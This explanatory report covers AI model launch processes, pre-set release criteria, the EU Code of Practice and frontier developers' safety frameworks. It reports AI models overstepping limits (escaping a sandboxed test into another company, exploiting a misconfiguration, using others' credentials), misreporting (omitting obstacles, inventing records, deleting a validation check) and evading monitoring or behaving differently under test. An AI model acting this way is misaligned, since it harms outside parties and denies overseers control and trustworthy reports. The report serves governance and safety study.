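# Launch Processes and Pre-Set Release Criteria for AI Models

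## What a model launch decides, and what it means to set the criteria in advance

A model launch is the series of decisions by which an AI developer puts a trained model into use, first among its own staff and later, usually, among the public. Launches of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, attract the most scrutiny. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, but leaves open what the model can do. Before public use, someone has to decide which version to offer, to whom, with what protections, and on what evidence. The formal choice is the go/no-go decision, in which the developer can release the model, delay it, restrict it to certain users, or stop the launch.

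Developers also do much of their work on a model in this interval. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its routine is to adjust the model to human preferences, have testers attack it on purpose (red-teaming), test it for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and add monitoring and enforcement around the product. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, including refusal training, classifiers that screen for misuse, monitoring, access limits and security. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

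Ordinary software is a poor guide to all this. A programmer who adds an export button knows that the program can now export files, because she wrote the lines that do it, and a tester can check the button against a specification. Nobody writes a frontier model's abilities into it. The developer discovers them by testing, so a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to draw it out. Nor can the testing ever be complete. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, the company concedes that it cannot put a model into every situation it might meet, and that it relies on proxies. (Alignment here means the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends.)

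A new version can also get worse in ways that nobody chose. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes from the system card of two OpenAI models of late 2026. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI found both models more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They had also become easier to talk out of their refusals, and OpenAI had to adjust them.

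If a model fails after launch, a developer that runs it on its own computers can roll it back, which means withdrawing the model or update and restoring the earlier version. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file, run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer can't withdraw those copies, so the evidence it has on the day of publication must be strong enough to justify a permanent release.

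Testing a model can even harm outsiders, which is rare for a product still in development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and had no part in the test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were never aboard. Developers therefore need to start asking whether a model is safe well before its public release.

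### From the sandbox to the public

OpenAI addressed that problem in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists four layers of defence that OpenAI uses throughout: the model's own alignment, limits on the files, tools and networks it can reach, classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with people ready to step in. The emphasis on each layer changes from stage to stage.

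During research, OpenAI relies on confinement because it believes alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models in sandboxes, closed computing environments without an internet connection, and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. It monitors everything these models produce. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI wants such a system. An agent (a model that takes actions by itself) exploited a faulty setting in the service that translates internet names into addresses to query an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The 35-second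 figure excludes the time before a person or an automatic rule gives the order, which was the most important part of the September delay.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff for practical work, before or without public release. At OpenAI, this is when the model leaves the sandbox and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. 日本時事新聞 describes the tests that come first. Some look for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it writes out that intention while reasoning. OpenAI then considers the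 staff's experience with the model when deciding on public release.

External deployment gives a model many more users and tasks, and some of the new users will try to make it do harm. Before this step, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, repeats automated attacks on the model and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts from the internal stage for signs that the underlying behaviour has changed. A developer can also stage the release, widening access from vetted testers to the public with a decision at each step.

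Each of these gates needs a launch criterion, which is a condition the model must meet before it can move to the next stage of use or release. In OpenAI's scheme, the public launch is the last of several gates. Moving the model out of the sandbox, a step customers don't see, may carry as much risk as the public launch.

### Quality, severe harm and everyday behaviour

Launch criteria differ in what they protect. A model meets product-quality criteria if it does customers' work better than its predecessor, quickly enough and at an acceptable cost. If the developer misjudges this, it loses money and customers. Most companies make such judgements all the time, and outsiders have little reason to hold them to a rule.

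Severe-harm criteria concern events such as a biological attack or a large-scale cyberattack. Developers cannot measure these harms in a trial, so they measure a model's dangerous abilities instead. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, once reached, requires stated safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of senior staff, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then judges the residual risk.

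Crossing a capability threshold is more like changing category than failing a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the still higher Critical level for cybersecurity, and the model was released publicly in September 2026 with stronger safeguards. A risk threshold caps the probability and severity of the harm that remains possible after safeguards. A model can be above a capability threshold but below a risk threshold, and arguments about a launch are usually about whether the model meets both conditions.

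Criteria for everyday behaviour cover what the model does during normal work. OpenAI tests whether its agents get around explicit denials, mislead users about obstacles, destroy or expose data, act on unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the company's published rules of conduct. In audits, it has caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and in one case inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Counting works for these criteria because a developer can run a thousand tasks, count the violations and set a behaviour threshold, which is a limit on how often the model may do something unwanted in tests.

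These categories can conflict. An agent that deletes a validation check because it blocks progress may finish more tasks, and so score better on a crude measure of quality. A tendency to exceed small permissions is also more serious in a model that can break into other companies' systems. A later model in a series is not guaranteed a launch. OpenAI reports that it released GPT-6 Astra but held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

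### What "pre-defined" requires

A developer can claim to have set its criteria in advance after doing very little. In the strict sense, a criterion is pre-defined, or pre-registered, only if the developer fixes four things before anyone knows the model's results: the test, the pass mark, the number of attempts, and the consequence. Medical researchers similarly register the outcome they will measure before a trial begins, so that they cannot pick the most flattering one at the end.

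A developer that sets release criteria in advance must specify the test, including the tasks, the tools the model may use, the version of the model and the scoring method. The pass mark can be a number, or a description precise enough that two competent readers would apply it the same way. The developer must also fix how many tries the model gets at each task and how many times the whole test will be run. More tries per task make a test for dangerous abilities more likely to detect them, while more runs of a behaviour test make it easier to pass if the developer keeps the best one. Finally, the developer must commit to what it will do if the model passes or fails.

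Suppose a developer writes down, months before launch: "The model may exceed its permissions in no more than 1 of the 100 tasks in our agent test." This sets a limit in advance, but it doesn't specify how many times the developer may run the test or what happens if the model fails. Suppose also that the model exceeds its permissions 3 per cent of the time, three times the limit. It still has about a one-in-five chance of passing any single run by luck. When it fails the first run, the team decides that some of the tasks were ambiguous and keeps rerunning the test until the fifth run produces only one violation, which the system card reports as a pass. Over five independent runs, a model with this violation rate has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. The developer never changed or hid its criterion, and it could have launched without breaking its word even if all five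 runs had failed.

Most published criteria fall short of this standard in some way. The *Preparedness Framework* firmly rules out deploying a model that fails, but its pass mark, "sufficiently minimized", is a matter of judgement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares developers' policies. It quotes Microsoft as saying that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the other developers, heavily emphasise quantitative benchmarks. A developer may have fixed the missing parts in an internal test plan, but an outsider cannot tell that from the published policy.

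For everyday behaviour, OpenAI bases its training and deployment decisions on a broad body of evidence, including observations from internal use and the results of adversarial testing, and does not claim to decide by fixed scores. A serious reason for this is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then act differently, so a score can make a model look better or worse than it is. This supports looking at more than the score, but it does not explain why a developer could not also commit in advance to what it would do if a score were bad.

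The strict definition allows developers to revise their criteria. A developer that finds a test has become too easy may replace it for the next model, but may not change the test for a model whose results it has already seen.

### How the practice began

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the founding idea, a responsible scaling policy, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023). Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more powerful. The proposal therefore covered training as well as release. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a developer was keeping its commitments, and changes to the policy to be unhurried and transparent.

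Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy in the same month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. It warned at the outset that its rules would need rapid revision, unlike the fairly stable biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It did revise them often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) likewise calls a "living document".

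At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. A published policy does not necessarily include a strict launch criterion. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting a deployment in only nine, with none in the policies of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

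These documents, now generally called safety and security frameworks, are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and OpenAI has produced a separate framework to meet its obligations in California and under the EU's Code of Practice.

Each developer still sets its own release criteria. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed setting some criteria jointly. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building anything beyond the next one. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. To compare models on a common scale, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece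 of text, along with other evaluations.

Even choosing a test in advance is hard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot verify, and the company has not said how anyone would enforce the limits.

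## What a safety and security framework contains

At first, companies organised their safety and security frameworks however they liked. In July 2025, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gave them a common outline. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting over nine months, with comments from AI companies and civil society groups.

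The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which in the EU's AI Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters say in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they wrote the text for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urge the Commission to update it or add other tests.

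The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Commitment 1 is to have a framework, and most of the others determine what goes into it.

### From a list of risks to a launch decision

A developer first decides which harms to consider. Measure 2.1 requires it to search widely, from public health to fundamental rights, and always to include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). A biological scenario might list the steps someone with basic laboratory training would take, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and mark those where a model could help.

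Commitment 3 covers analysis. The developer gathers outside information such as incident records and forecasts (Measure 3.1), tests the model (3.2), works out how the harm would unfold (3.3), estimates its probability and severity (3.4), and keeps collecting evidence after release (3.5). Some testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody thought to ask about. Appendix 3 gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most tests. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the developer has searched and found nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. The final estimate can be a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate", so a developer can complete the analysis without putting a number on the risk.

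Measure 4.1 covers the launch criterion. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define "systemic risk tiers". These are capability thresholds, although the developer may add other measures, such as how often the model misbehaves. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, a developer whose models had passed the top tier would have no rule for its next model. Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

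A developer must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, or users may find a way round the safeguards. For example, if a tier begins at a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks, a developer might treat a model that scores 40 per cent as having reached it. The Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin.

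Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

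Each company still chooses how much risk it will accept. A developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It may then revise the framework (Measure 1.3), and no measure freezes the tiers while a model is in testing, so a company could see a bad score, raise the tier and launch. The chapter's wording therefore supports a weaker conclusion than that of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which argues that companies cannot adjust their tolerance near a launch because they define their tiers beforehand. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes much the same case as CSET.

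A company that changed a tier after seeing test results would have to record the change and its reasons in a changelog, justify how the new tier keeps the risk acceptable, and give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4). These requirements may well deter most companies. But tiers that a developer can change after seeing the results are not strictly pre-defined. The Code also doesn't set how many times a developer may run a test.

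### Safeguards, and why security belongs in the same document

Once a developer knows which tier a model has reached, it has to apply safeguards suited to that tier. Measure 5.1 lists the usual ones, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, screening inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The amount of testing they need depends on how heavily the launch decision relies on them.

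Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can remove these safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason for protecting the weights of dangerous models. Theft also bypasses the launch criteria, so a model that the developer judged too dangerous to release can still be put into use, and the developer cannot roll it back. Frontier developers therefore cover safety and security in one policy.

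Security also has to be in place earlier than the other safeguards, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them, while a misuse classifier does little until the model has users. Commitment 6 therefore applies throughout the model's life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by taking it.

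Measure 6.1 requires the developer to state which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and an established attack infrastructure. The developer has to plan for a hostile government only if it expects one to attack. It must also plan for insiders, and the Code counts AI models as possible insiders. Appendix 4 therefore lists isolated environments that stop a model from copying out its own weights, along with more familiar precautions such as encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the weights. The risk from models has been harder to dismiss as remote since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test and into another company.

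Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to capability thresholds, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, it recommends "level 2+", which covers insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost. For the biological level, it reasons that the people such a model would help most have few resources and so are unlikely to manage a difficult theft. That is plausible for the first theft, but less reassuring if a better-equipped group steals the weights and passes them on.

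Google DeepMind also argues that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole field adopts them, because attackers can go to whichever developer has the weakest protection. It therefore allows itself a lower level of protection if that matches what other companies apply to similar models. Each concession is reasonable by itself, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard.

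### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

The remaining commitments require the developer to record the decision and assign people to it. Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office (Commitment 7). The report must describe the model and its intended behaviour (Measure 7.1), explain why the developer judges its risks acceptable (7.2), and give the test results (7.3), with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection matters because a developer that picks its own examples can make almost any result look convincing.

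The AI Office doesn't approve launches in advance. The developer must send it the report by the day of release (Measure 7.7). If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding. Users could therefore have a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete evidence. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines its justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models (Measure 7.6).

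Commitment 8 covers how a company divides responsibility for risk among its staff. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk management, managing risk, monitoring it, and checking that the arrangements work. A company can satisfy the measure by following a model structure in which the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

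If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office (Measure 9.3). The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

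Measure 10.2 requires the developer to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and allows it to remove sensitive material. The public may therefore know much less about a launch than the AI Office does.

### A filled-in example: OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company completes this outline. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice, including rules that go beyond the law. For legal purposes, the newer document is OpenAI's official framework in California and, in Europe, the public summary of a fuller framework.

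OpenAI uses the Code's four compulsory risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Because these thresholds apply to a single incident, a model that helped thousands of minor fraudsters could cause more than $1 billion of damage in total without meeting either one, although OpenAI's wording leaves room for other severe harms.

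OpenAI divides cyber capability into three tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model gives no more help than public resources do, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
- At Tier 2, it removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
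- At Tier 3, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

Much of the difference between these tiers is a matter of judgement, and two experts could disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened". OpenAI limits such disagreement by setting performance levels for its automated tests in advance. The tests can help rule out a higher tier when a model scores low, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached that tier. Specialists then examine the model, and OpenAI makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. In some doubtful cases, it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

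The launch rule in this document is much the same as the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk, and its tier tables don't list the safeguards each tier requires. The document has a narrower scope than the Code. It applies to models released to the public, but to internal deployment only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

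OpenAI also commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold, as Measure 7.2 of the Code requires. Suppose OpenAI releases a model because a classifier blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. It should record that the case for release would fail if attackers found a reliable way around the classifier. A company that writes this down at launch will find it harder to argue later that such a discovery makes no difference. If one of the conditions occurs, OpenAI commits in Europe to reassess the risk and update the Model Report as appropriate, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

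Large parts of the document are provisional. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and says the same of its loss-of-control tiers, except the parts about AI that improves itself. It publishes no tier table for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before it. The argument is reasonable, because a campaign consists of many accounts acting together and a test of one model may not reveal it, but it leaves OpenAI with no published launch criterion for one of its four risks. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four and allows other kinds of criteria only for other risks. The fuller framework that OpenAI gives to the AI Office may contain measurable tiers for manipulation.

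The loss-of-control table has a different difficulty. A model reaches Tier 3 partly by being so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. A developer would need to recognise this from tests in which the model might also evade detection. OpenAI would therefore have to act well before the evidence was clear, perhaps at Tier 2, where a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

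### How precisely companies describe the launch step

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code, is much more specific. A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants its advanced cyber abilities, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

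The requirements for a biological tier are stricter. The developer must verify that testers have spent thousands of hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round the safeguards in general. The developer also may not publish the weights. A model that could succeed at eight-hour machine-learning projects half the time, or more than double researchers' speed, needs a safety case before internal use, and both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve the safety case.

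METR cautions that these safeguards may not be sufficient and that the template isn't necessarily what it considers a good policy. No company has to follow the template, but it is useful because it shows that a developer can write down a pass mark and a consequence for each stage before the science is settled. METR's later edition (2025) marks which passages come from California's law and which METR added as examples or good practice.

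Companies' own documents leave more to judgement. In version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind treats a model as acceptable for release if it has reached none of the framework's capability levels. If it has reached a misuse level, the company may release it publicly once it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For the more serious levels, it also prepares a safety case. The company may consider what other public models can already do, so a rival's poorly protected model can make it easier for Google to release its own. This is reasonable because a second source of the same dangerous help adds less risk than the first, but it makes the criterion depend on events outside the company that no one can fix in advance.

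Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a committee or an officer. It may also skip the full assessment before a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if that function accepts the risk. When a model reaches an early-warning level, the company may raise that level if it finds that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the threshold itself.

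Meta's current document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is clearer about who decides and what safeguards must achieve. Meta (2026) announced it on 8 April as a stricter replacement for its earlier framework. Two named officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign each model a risk level before safeguards. A model is High if its release could substantially contribute to a scenario leading to catastrophe. Meta may deploy a High model only after it has defined, put in place and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which the model could not contribute substantially to any such scenario. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the first model launched after this change, describes the evidence and governance process behind the deployment decision.

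That is a demanding standard, but Meta can apply it flexibly, because it has no fixed set of tests and chooses them according to each model's abilities and the latest research. Outsiders therefore know what result Meta has to reach, but not which tests it will use to show that it has. The security commitment is less firm at the Critical level, the highest, where Meta promises to prevent theft of the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The commitment for the High level, just below, has no such qualification, though theft of a Critical model would presumably do more damage.

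METR's December 2025 comparison is a useful guide to Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* both state conditions for halting a deployment. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, which makes its framework closer to Google DeepMind's than to METR's template. Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* considers a model safe and secure to launch when tests show no significant regressions compared with versions Cohere has already launched. An outsider could hold Cohere to that criterion, but it compares a model only with its predecessors, and Cohere judges which regressions are significant.

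### A duty to publish and a duty to comply

A law can require a developer to publish its criteria, to follow the criteria it has published, or to meet a standard set by someone else. If the law only requires publication, a developer could comply and still ignore its own criteria. If the developer must also follow them, vague promises are safer for it than precise ones because they are harder to break.

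California's Senate Bill 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though each developer still chooses its own thresholds. They must also issue transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI has organised its document to cover both. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Under this kind of rule, OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it released a model after finding the residual risk unacceptable, but not merely because another expert would have set a lower threshold.

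The EU rules go further, although the Code itself is optional. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing it in July 2025, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but the legal obligations apply to new models released since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations by requesting information, obtaining access to a model and having a model recalled.

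According to the opening of the European Commission text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer could define its tiers, keep to them, publish its summary and still be found not to have adequately reduced the risk. But the Code leaves each developer to define acceptable risk for itself, so the Commission has no numerical limit to apply. It would have to show that the developer's justification was inadequate, using evidence that comes largely from the developer's own Model Report.

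## How release thresholds are defined and measured

Regulators of older dangerous industries often set a limit on risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The US aviation regulator wants failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers could set similar limits.

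To apply a risk threshold in the simplest way, the developer lists the scenarios in which the model could contribute to harm despite its safeguards, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The risk R is calculated from p, the probability of a scenario over some period, such as a year, and s, the harm it would do, in deaths or dollars. The developer may proceed if R is below the limit. Since criminals attack hospitals and power companies even without using the model, p should normally be the increase in probability that the model causes.

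A single total for expected deaths does not show how likely or how severe the harm is. A 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten thousand deaths both come to one expected death, though few people would regard them as equally acceptable. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a probability with a number of deaths, so that the permitted probability can fall as the number of deaths rises.

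### Why developers test for abilities instead

Risk thresholds have some advantages over capability thresholds. They apply to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may lead a developer to restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also put different dangers on one scale. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately could be accepting ten times as many expected deaths in one field as in the other without noticing. And a company that has fixed its limit beforehand can't wait to see the risk estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

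Nobody can estimate p reliably. Aircraft engineers can learn from records of part failures and decades of flights, but AI developers have no comparable record of terrorists using chatbots. The probability of an attack depends on how many people want to attempt one, how many of them would use this model, how often its help would make the difference, and how often someone would stop them. If the true value of each factor could be three times higher or lower than the developer's best guess, their product could be 81 times higher or lower. A developer that estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 therefore can't exclude a risk close to 1 in 1,000.

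A general-purpose model also has too many uses for anyone to list every scenario. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Motivated reasoning then affects the assumptions behind p instead of the choice of limit, and outsiders may find it harder to spot there. Someone also has to decide how much harm the model's benefits justify, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim to make that decision than companies.

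They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide about a particular model. Risk estimates may inform that decision but should not settle it until they become more reliable. The computing power used in training is an even cruder guide, suitable only for identifying models that need a closer look, as the EU does with its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

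Developers had already begun setting capability thresholds, though mostly without risk thresholds. METR finds that most published policies define dangerous levels of ability and compare test results with them. A capability threshold is much easier to test than a risk threshold because it leaves out the number of attackers, their intentions and the strength of society's defences, but this omission is also its main weakness. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm without asking how likely it is to do so, which can make a threshold too strict. The threshold can also be too lenient, because a model just below it with a hundred million users may do more damage than one just above it with fifty.

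Companies' own documents sometimes blur the distinction between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. In 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it didn't define them by probability or severity. Google DeepMind's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability times severity, so an evaluator who takes this wording literally has to estimate the risk.

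### From a feared harm to a pass mark

A developer can't test directly for a catastrophe, so it has to translate the harm it fears into a score. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts by defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's legal framework. The Preparedness Framework then describes how a model could contribute to severe harm. In one scenario, someone with only basic technical training and no government support uses a model to make a known biological weapon.

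OpenAI derives a capability threshold from this scenario. A model reaches it by giving such people meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can't safely test this directly, so it uses proxy tests. These cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. For each automated test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance which signals that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

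OpenAI has two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Enables people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a biological threat without human help |
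| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

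Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. It then adds an alert threshold, which should give warning before a model reaches the critical level. The company tests its models only at intervals, so when it sets this threshold it has to consider how fast they are improving as well as how capable they are now.

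Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, and models usually gain 10 points between full assessments. An alert at 45 is then early enough, since a model just below it would probably reach no more than 55 before Google tested again. If models start gaining 20 points between assessments, the same model could reach 65 without setting off the alert. Google would then have to lower the alert threshold or test more often, and its framework provides for both.

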